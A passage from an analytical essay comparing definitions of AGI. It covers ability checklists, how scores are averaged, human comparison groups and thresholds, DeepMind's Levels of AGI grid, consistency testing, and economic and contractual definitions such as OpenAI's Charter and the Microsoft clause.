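| Motor output | Left out, except for moving a pointer (1 point, under speed) | Part of generation, including control of a body or robot |
| Social cognition | No heading; 2 points for theory of mind, with other social skills spread over knowledge and vision | One of the ten, including cooperation, negotiation and persuasion |
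| Metacognition | No heading; avoiding hallucinations (4 points) covers some of it | One of the ten, including judging one's own confidence and catching errors |
| Speed | One of the ten | Outside the ten, but to be measured on every task |
| Planning | 1 point, under reasoning | Part of executive functions, with setting and keeping goals |
| Learning | Mostly under long-term memory storage | One of the ten, separate from memory |
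| School subjects | Three of the ten | Spread over perception, generation, memory, reasoning and problem solving |

These differences can change how a system is rated. Suppose a model does very well on exams but cannot plan, detect its own errors or infer what other people are thinking. On the 2025 list, it could lose one point for planning, four for hallucinations and two for theory of mind, and still score 93%. On DeepMind's list, it would probably fall below the median on three of the ten faculties: executive functions, metacognition and social cognition.

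The opposite happens with a model that can do everything but takes an hour over each answer. It could lose all ten points for speed on the 2025 list. DeepMind's profile would show no weakness, and the model's slowness would appear in a separate measurement. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They still regard it as important, since a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time.

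The treatment of planning seems the weakest part of the 2025 list. An assistant that couldn't plan would fail at most long pieces of work, yet it could score 99%. Psychologists have good reason to give planning little space in an IQ test, because an hour or two is too short to observe how someone organises a month's work. That limit doesn't apply to a machine that can work for a month while testers watch.

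### Adding up unequal abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. This fits poorly with their comparison of the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Khoja and Hiscott also suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. If so, the natural measure would be the lowest of the ten scores, which is zero for GPT-5. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is also zero, because a single zero makes the product zero.

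Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for each of the ten scores, and p sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M as p runs from −1 to 1.

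| | Ordinary average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The table uses an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, but the table gives 16% because Fourati replaces each zero score with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. A floor a thousand times smaller would give 8%. The coherence measure depends much less on the floor, and would fall only from 24% to about 22% if the zero scores were left as zeros.

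A more serious problem is that a tiny improvement in the lowest score can greatly raise the coherence score. If GPT-5's storage rose from 0% to 1%, its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would jump from 24% to about 36%. That jump is hard to justify, because a system that can store 1% of what a person can is hardly more useful than one that can store nothing. Fourati, however, considers it a merit that progress on the weakest ability counts for more.

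Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves and its percentage of human ability are not in the same units. Other models have since passed 95% on that test.

The choice of tests can affect a score as much as the choice of average. Fourati applied the same formula to 17 public benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. None tested whether a model remembers anything between sessions, so that weakness could not lower the score. Fourati acknowledges that a total covers only the abilities on the list.

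Reynolds criticises equal weights for a different reason. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, so the two failures should not count equally. Reynolds sees intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", an idea philosophers of science use for biological species. Members of a species share many features because mechanisms such as reproduction keep those features together. Similarly, an intelligent being would have a set of abilities and mechanisms that keep them working together under stress.

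Reynolds proposes weighting each ability by its loading on *g* and by how much other abilities depend on it. The example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed. These weights give GPT-5 a total score of 64%, seven points higher than equal weights do. Reynolds's critique starts from GPT-5's lack of memory, but the proposed weights raise its score because they count storage for less and mathematics for more. Reynolds offers the weights only as an illustration, but the example shows that an ability's loading on *g* in people is a poor guide to how much a machine needs that ability.

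Reynolds's stability tests measure memory more directly. A tester teaches the system something, checks that it has learned the material, and tests it again after one, three and seven days in new sessions without notes. If it scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, it has kept 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, so its durable-learning score is 0.5. Two other scores measure whether the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays similar when conditions change and whether feedback reduces its errors. Reynolds combines the three scores with a geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.54, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary average. All these figures are illustrative, and Reynolds did not test any models.

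Human cases show why neither the average nor the minimum is satisfactory. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, and so zero overall by the geometric mean or the minimum, but nobody would conclude that the mathematician lacks general intelligence. Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ remained above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Some abilities are more essential than others, and an IQ score may not show which.

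Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They write that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would suffer from "amnesia", that other weights would be reasonable, and that people should report the whole profile along with the total. Reporting both seems best for anyone who wants to know what a system can do. Someone who needs a yes-or-no verdict must still decide how low any one score may be, and a minimum for each ability would be easier to understand than a special kind of average.

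### Do machines need human abilities?

The main argument for starting from human abilities is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also spent a century designing tests for separate abilities, and developers can use the score for each ability to see what to work on. An overall success rate on office tasks might show that a system fails a third of the time, but not whether it misread the screen, forgot its instructions or planned badly.

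Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for artificial systems. They also point out that some machines have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser pulses or producing finished images directly. A language model receives text as a stream of symbols, so it never has to recognise letters on a page. Burnell and colleagues decided that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye. They call their list a starting point and expect to add to it.

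Despite this objection, the lists still work as a test of whether a machine can do what people can. Extra abilities don't lower a system's score, and a missing ability is a real difference from people. But the objection does count against using the score to measure intelligence in general. An artificial scientist that couldn't hear and had a poor memory for faces might still make great discoveries, and its low marks would show only that it was unlike a person.

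A test designed for people may also measure a different ability in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard reasoning test, the taker completes a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same puzzles as text descriptions. A person's low score is usually evidence of weak reasoning, because nearly everyone who takes the test can see the shapes clearly, but these models' low scores on the visual version were mostly evidence of weak vision. GPT-5 may therefore have lost points for induction because of weak vision, for which it had already lost points under another heading.

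High scores can be misleading too. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn of the "ascription fallacy", the inference that a machine must think as people do because it gives the same answers. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave ordinary language models only a description of the structure of one of the standard experiments. Some of them predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, so accurate predictions can't show that a model works like a human mind.

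The fallacy is a greater danger for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to find out whether a system has the "underlying" abilities that people have. Burnell and colleagues ask only what a system can do, not how it does it. Both groups need test results to predict something beyond the test. For people, decades of data support such predictions, because those who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that many abilities of AI systems also improve together as developers use more computing power in training. But GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storage, so its score on one ability was a poor guide to its score on another. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work.

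Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against systems passing tests for the wrong reasons. Their definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can rephrase a question or replace an old test with a better one. Passing a particular test is usually necessary but not sufficient for credit. These rules make it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the questions, but they leave more to the grader's judgement.

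The two groups differ most over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that web search hides a weakness when a model uses it because it can't recall facts reliably. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that a history test would then measure search instead of memory, so they want people taking the test to have the same tools. Since they don't require any particular mechanism, a system that saved notes in files and consulted them the next day might score well for memory under their approach. Hendrycks and colleagues might still give it a very low score for memory storage.

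Reynolds suggests settling such cases by damaging the tool and measuring how much the system's performance falls. One imaginary system scores 80% on retrieval with its full working memory, 45% when testers shorten it and 20% without it. Another scores 80% with a database, 70% when testers corrupt 30% of the entries and 65% with no database. Reynolds regards the database as a genuine aid and the long working memory as a contortion. The experiment measures how much a system depends on a tool, but dependence is not always a fault. An accountant's work would also suffer badly without written records, and most clients would want their accountant to use them.

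Physical skill and initiative are easier to overlook, because a system can do well on both lists without much of either. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. Leaving out strength is reasonable, but catching a ball or tying a knot also depends heavily on the brain. DeepMind's list includes motor control as a small part of generation.

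Neither list requires a system to start anything by itself. Burnell and colleagues include the ability to set goals, but they treat what a system tends to do separately from what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues use a different term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A machine could therefore score 100% on their list and still do nothing until someone gave it a task. It would be an AGI by their definition but not by the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which requires "autonomous self-control".

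## How good must a system be, and compared with whom?

To decide whether a system qualifies, a definition that lists abilities also needs a threshold, the minimum level of each ability that counts. A threshold sorts systems into two classes and ignores all other differences. If the pass mark is 80, a system that scores 81 is classed with one that scores 100 and not with one that scores 79. People who define AGI usually set the threshold by comparison with humans, so that a system must match or beat some group of them at some share of what they do. "Human-level" can therefore mean very different things, depending on the group and the share.

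### From a typical adult to superintelligence

Shane Legg describes one of the lowest proposed standards, his "minimal AGI", in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). According to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a written summary of the interview, a system reaches this level when it can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can do, and artificial superintelligence would go beyond that. Legg treats the three as steps along a spectrum.

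Nobody has a complete list of what most people can do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg suggested a test that doesn't need one, in which people search for cognitive tasks at which the machine does worse than humans. If they can't find any with some effort, then "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI". The threshold therefore depends on how hard they look. Researchers paid to find failures might go on finding them for years in a system that a casual user would give up testing after an afternoon.

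In September 2026 Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Their launch essay reserves the term AGI for a system with "all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain", according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). This is close to Legg's full AGI and well above his minimal one. It is also stricter than Google's (2025) wording from seventeen months earlier, which required AGI only to match humans at "most cognitive tasks". The change may not be company policy, since the DeepMind Institute's website has a notice that its essays should not be taken as Google's official view.

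Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This tests invention because nobody had yet stated the theory in 1911, whereas someone who proves a famous conjecture starts from a statement that others have written down.

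The test would be hard to run. Any current language model has been trained on many explanations of relativity, so researchers would have to train a new one from scratch on the much smaller amount of text that survives from before 1911. If it failed, the cause might be a shortage of text rather than a lack of creativity. The examiners would also have to avoid hints, because asking for a theory in which matter bends space and time would give away the main idea. The test also has drawbacks as a definition, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it, and a machine might pass but be very bad at an ordinary task such as planning a wedding. Hassabis treats the test as an indicator of AGI, and he also expects a system to perform consistently across all domains.

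It isn't clear whether the institute's definition already includes this test. Einstein had a human brain, so "all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain" could cover his discoveries. The phrase could also mean only what every healthy brain does, such as seeing, remembering and planning, at an ordinary level. The first reading requires a machine to match the best person in every field, while the second might require it only to match a competent adult.

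In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good set a standard above every human being, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines, which would design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends only on that one activity, so a machine that was brilliant at designing AI but mediocre at everything else might start the explosion while falling far short of his definition.

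In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" lets a system fall short in a few domains, which Good's "all" does not. Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. One thinks like a person but much faster, another consists of many minds working together, and the third can think in ways that people can't. A mind of the first kind that was no cleverer than a good scientist but ran a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. It would meet Bostrom's definition only if speed counts as performance.

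### The Levels of AGI grid

Legg and seven co-authors at Google DeepMind had earlier proposed a series of thresholds instead of a single one. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), draws six principles from nine existing definitions. Among these principles are that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and so shouldn't require consciousness or human-like understanding. A definition should also require both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.

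The fourth principle is that a definition should judge what a system can do, even if nobody has deployed it, because legal or ethical concerns can keep a capable system out of use. The fifth is that test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if such tasks are harder to score. The last is that a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, as engineers grade self-driving cars by level.

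The resulting grid has a row for each level of performance, with one column for narrow systems and another for general systems. A level such as "90th percentile" means the system does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software; compilers | Services where people do the work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
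| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks on command | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; the best language models, at short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
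| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold; the game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of September 2023 were competent at a few tasks but only emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Since a system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, they rated all these models Emerging AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that such models were already AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers aren't reliably correct. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

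They have since renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but left the general column empty above Level 1. In the 2025 interview, Legg still saw weaknesses in continual learning and visual reasoning. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, as Constantin reports.

Morris and colleagues didn't supply a test for their levels, so nobody can settle a model's level simply by testing it. They left open which tasks to include, whether any are compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They require a given level on "most" tasks, but elsewhere they expect the necessary share to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks would be a Competent AGI by the first wording but not by the second.

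Morris and colleagues also depart in one place from their first principle, which is to classify systems by what they can do. A calculator does arithmetic better than any human, so on performance alone it belongs with Stockfish in the superhuman row of the grid. They put it at Level 0 because they don't consider it AI.

A system may also perform at a lower level in use than it is capable of. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, despite giving hands the wrong number of fingers. But most users wrote poor prompts and got poorer pictures, so Morris and colleagues thought the system might be only Competent in practice. They grade autonomy separately, on a scale from a person doing everything, through AI as tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. A more capable system makes the higher grades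 possible, but its owners can still choose a lower one.

### A typical person is not typical at everything

Burnell and colleagues score systems on ten cognitive faculties. They write that a system above the human median on all ten would match the capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but not of people's abilities across all ten, because very few people are above the median on every one.

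If the ten abilities were independent, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be (½)¹⁰, or one in 1,024, the same as the chance of tossing ten heads in a row.

Real abilities are correlated, however. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of zero, and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. Each score is then the sum of two independent parts with the same spread, a general part that all ten scores share and a specific part that belongs to one ability. A score is above the median when its specific part is greater than the negative of the general part. A person is therefore above the median on everything if the negative of the general part is lower than all ten specific parts. These eleven values are independent draws from the same bell curve, and each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of being above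 the median on everything is one in eleven.

The reversed general part is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order, so the number of abilities on which a person is above the median is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to ten. This gives the last column of this table.

| Above the median on | Share of people if abilities are independent | Share of people if each pair correlates at 0.5 |
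|---|---|---|
| At least six of the ten | 38% | 45% |
| At least nine of the ten | 1.1% | 18% |
| All ten | 0.1% | 9% |

If a machine is exactly at the median on all ten abilities, and the abilities are correlated as before, then out of every eleven people, on average, one is worse than the machine at everything, one is better at everything, and nine are better at some things and worse at others. So ten of the eleven are better than the machine at something. Ten of the eleven also fall below the median on at least one ability, which Burnell and colleagues would call a significant cognitive weakness in a machine.

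With the same correlations, only about one person in 100,000 would reach their higher standard, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Their description of this standard is more accurate, though. They say that a system meeting it could match almost anyone, and about 93% of people would fall below it on every faculty.

The change from "most" to "all" in Google's and the institute's wordings makes a large difference. By this calculation, nearly half of people are above the median on most of the ten abilities, but fewer than a tenth are above it on all of them. If AGI means matching a typical person, a machine with a typical person's weak spots should qualify. If it means being at least typical at everything, nearly everyone fails, and calling the standard "human-level" is misleading.

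The Levels grid raises the standard further by comparing systems only with skilled adults. Suppose a tenth of adults have each of ten professional skills. Someone in the better half of those with a given skill would then be in the top 5% of all adults. If the skills were independent, about one person in ten trillion would reach that level in all ten, and there are only a few billion adults. Real skills do cluster, but nobody has time to master ten professions. If Morris and colleagues graded people as they grade machines, on a list full of professional tasks, most people would be at the Emerging level.

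### Which people, and with what tools?

The choice of reference group matters most for skills that few people have. Suppose a program translates a third of a set of Japanese sentences correctly. It would beat nearly all the world's adults, who can't read Japanese, and lose to nearly every professional translator. Morris and colleagues avoid comparing systems with all adults. For example, they measure English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. But the reference group then differs for every task, so the standard does not describe any actual person.

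The five tasks that the psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed for an AGI mix these standards. A machine should understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Most adults can follow a film, but very few can do the last two tasks. Morris and colleagues note that failing some of these tasks might show that a system isn't an AGI, but passing them all might not be enough to show that it is one.

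Even after choosing a comparison group, one has to measure its performance. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning, has a human baseline of 83.7%, the average score of nine people. Its developers once reported that this was higher than the score of every model they had tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed out the claim. The claim was never secure, because nine people were too few to establish a lead of 1.8 points. If individual scores varied by about ten points, the average would have a typical error of more than three points.

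The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. Most people can't multiply 317 by 913 in their heads, but they can with a pencil, and a phone makes it easy. Morris and colleagues think the right comparison depends on the purpose. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one should compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, because those are the drivers it would replace. The comparison is no longer useful if people may also use the system being tested, since anyone who copied its answers would do at least as well as it does.

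In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that we shouldn't measure AGI against people at all. In the paper's opening example, a company invites a customer to try its new AI. The customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that it has built human-level AI, and that most people couldn't do these things either.

Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this condition if machines can learn even one thing that people can't. Yampolskiy's examples include telling someone's age, sex and smoking habits from an image of the retina, and recovering passwords from the sound of typing. Yann LeCun gives another example. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon scrambled the order of a baby's fibres, LeCun is sure that the child would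 never learn to see as well as other people. The same scrambling would not affect some simple neural networks, because they make no assumptions about which points in an image are neighbours.

On this definition, human-level AI is not AGI, and AGI is the same thing as superintelligence. The examples show that people can't learn everything. But the definition is too strict to be much use, because if each of two machines could learn one thing that the other couldn't, neither would count as general, however much they could both learn. Yampolskiy also concludes that there can be no delay between AGI and superintelligence, since they are the same, but this is only a conclusion about what to call them. If a machine that could learn everything arrived ten years after human-level AI, people would still have ten years to prepare, whichever of the two they called AGI.

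### Right once or right every time

A standard also has to specify how often a system must succeed. Marcus's definition of AGI, for example, requires reliability comparable to that of human intelligence. The directors of the DeepMind Institute think AGI is near but concede that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity, according to a French report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*.

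*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions of one task. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on the questions repeatedly, which let them compare how often a model was right once with how often it was right every time.

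The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and got every family right at least once in four tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the different versions, they averaged only 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, equivalent to failing about ten of the 136 families, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). One of the weaker models succeeded at least once on nearly every family but was consistent on only 18.6%.

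The gap suggests that the models usually had the ability but didn't always use it. Some of the successes may have been luck, though, because a model that guesses at a small number of mugs has a fair chance of being right once in four tries. Images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person, so these scores are not failure rates for easy questions in general. This was in effect the search that Legg proposed for tasks at which machines do worse than people. They found hundreds, at a time when AI was also making formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

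People make mistakes too. Someone who answers easy questions correctly 99% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time. Legg points out that even surgeons can't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. To compare people and machines fairly, we would also have to test people's consistency, which is difficult because people remember their earlier answers, while a model starts afresh each time.

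The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose two models each get 97% of answers right. One always fails on the same three questions in a hundred, and the other fails at random. If each question comes up four times, the first model will be right all four times on 97% of the questions, but the second will be on only 89%. Users of the first can learn which questions not to ask it, while users of the second have to check everything.

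Random errors do the most damage in long tasks, where a single mistake can spoil the result. A system with a 97% chance of getting each step right will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only 54% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would add less than three percentage points to its score on single questions, but would let it complete the task without a mistake 98% of the time.

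## What changes when the standard is paid work, profit or a legal test?

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, with an "employment test". Programs would be tested on whole jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI.

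The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, reprints Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor, but at least eight of the jobs are mainly manual, such as dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the employment test as harder than earning a degree alongside human students. It also ranks the test as harder than the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house, a task that a housekeeper's job would include.

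Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all the jobs in his employment test, and replied that "humans do all of those things". But no single human does all of them, so the test is a good way to judge whether machines could replace human labour, but far too hard for judging whether one machine is as intelligent as one person.

Machines can also replace workers without passing it. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what people did. Electric street lights, for example, put lamplighters out of work by removing the need to light each lamp by hand.

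### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Nearly every term in this definition can be interpreted in more than one way.

"Highly autonomous" describes how little supervision a system needs, not whose goals it pursues. A system that needed approval for every step would not meet this standard, even if it let one person do the work of fifty. "Systems" is plural, so a thousand specialised programs might qualify together, as Drexler's collection of AI services would. The wording in OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft is "a highly autonomous system", which seems to require a single system.

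"Outperform", the word in OpenAI's Charter, is a stricter standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". Fortune (2025) paraphrases the Charter's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which lowers the standard by accepting a tie and leaving out manual work. OpenAI doesn't specify which humans AI must outperform. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's definition at the Exceptional level of their grid, which is the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

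It is unclear whether "work" includes manual jobs. Morris and colleagues infer that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since companies close departments for many reasons and OpenAI later returned to robotics. GDPval, a test of economically valuable work that OpenAI published in 2025, is a better guide. Its tasks come from 44 occupations that account for a lot of wages and are done mostly on a computer. METR's *AGI* avoids the ambiguity by specifying "non-physical work". It requires the work to be done at an expert level and includes projects that last for months.

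"Most" could refer to tasks, workers, hours or wages. In a hypothetical town, paid work consists of 100 tasks, for which employers pay $100 million a year. A new system outperforms people only at office support and routine writing.

| Kind of work | Number of tasks | Annual wages | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office support | 40 | $20 million | Yes |
| Routine writing and bookkeeping | 20 | $20 million | Yes |
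| Management, medicine and law | 15 | $35 million | No |
| Manual work | 25 | $25 million | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **$100 million** | **60% of tasks, 40% of wages** |

The system is an AGI by number of tasks but not by wages. If manual work doesn't count, it does 60 of the remaining 75 tasks (80%), which account for $40 million of the remaining $75 million in wages (53%), so it qualifies by either measure.

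Wages are a better measure than the number of tasks in one respect. Someone could raise the system's share of tasks just by dividing "answering the telephone" into ten kinds of call, but its share of wages would stay the same, because the total wages for answering the telephone wouldn't change.

Wages are an unstable measure because they change when machines take over the work. Suppose the system is cheap to run, and employers cut what they pay people for the 60 tasks by three-quarters, from $40 million to $10 million. The town's wage bill falls to $70 million, and the system's share of it falls from 40% to 14%, although the system can still do everything it could before. People also move into other jobs. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and now fewer than one in fifty does. Machines do most of the farm work of 1800, but people don't consider tractors AGI. A definition based on paid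 work therefore needs a fixed date for both the list of tasks and the wages.

### Ability, use and what nobody pays for

Morris and colleagues see two advantages in the Charter's definition. It depends on what systems do, regardless of how they do it, and economic value is a way to measure the result. An employer doesn't need a theory of the mind to find out whether a program does the accounts more cheaply and accurately than the present staff.

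A system only produces economic value when someone uses it. A program might diagnose illnesses better than doctors do and still earn nothing, because the law reserves diagnosis for doctors or because each consultation costs $500 to run and a doctor charges $100. The word "outperform" suggests that the ability is enough. If the standard were the number of workers replaced, the same program could become an AGI when a parliament changed the law.

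A standard based on economic value also misses some abilities. A nanny is paid to calm a frightened child, while a parent uses the same skill unpaid. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as abilities without a clear price. They allow that these may count indirectly, through sales of books and films or the success of a chief executive, but they doubt that prices capture everything people mean by intelligence. Because the standard requires only "most" paid work, a system could also meet it while being very bad at everything unpaid and at nearly half of what is paid.

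Profit can also be the test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* that language models were close to passing Turing's test, and that passing it would reveal little about their effect on society. He proposed giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it could turn this into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on a long, realistic task, but worry that a test which rewards only profit could encourage dangerous behaviour.

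A program could also pass by luck. A gambler who starts with $100,000 and makes fair bets until the money either reaches $1 million or runs out will succeed one time in ten. If ten developers entered programs that only gambled, one would pass on average. To rule out luck, the examiners would have to repeat the test many times, with $100,000 each time.

### Transformative AI

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society, without reference to its abilities. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy adopted the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone recommend the term because AI could change society enormously without reaching human-level abilities.

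A system that could only design materials might be transformative if it led to very cheap energy, while a machine that could do everything people can do would transform nothing if its owners kept it locked in a laboratory. The definition suits people who want to prepare for upheaval, since they need to know how much will change more than whether the cause counts as intelligent.

No one can apply this definition to a new system. Historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution began, and the people living through it had even less evidence. A growth rate would be easier to check. METR lists growth of 10% a year in world output among the economic definitions of AGI, citing a suggestion by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. At that rate the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. But growth has many causes, so economists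 would have to work out how much of it was due to AI. A growth threshold would also exclude an AI that wrecked the economy, even though it would change society at least as much as one that doubled the economy's size.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For almost seven years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on a definition of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Microsoft would have no rights to an AGI. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing one.

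The contract became public years later, as an exhibit in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It borrowed the Charter's definition almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI let the six members of its nonprofit board decide when a system met this definition. Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, reportedly worried that its partner would declare AGI too early.

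In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to a profit figure of about $100 billion, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI had limited what its investors could earn, and the limit for the first round was 100 times the money they put in. The figure was therefore the sum that OpenAI would owe its backers, not an estimate of what an intelligent machine could earn.

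Accounts of the report differ on two points. The first is whether the systems must actually generate the profits, as heise online describes, or need only "the ability to generate" them, as in the passage Willison quotes. OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the profits had to be real, AGI was many years away, however capable the models became, but if ability was enough, OpenAI could have used a business plan to argue for an earlier date. The second point is how the profits relate to the Charter's standard. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents them as an addition to it, so a system would have to meet both.

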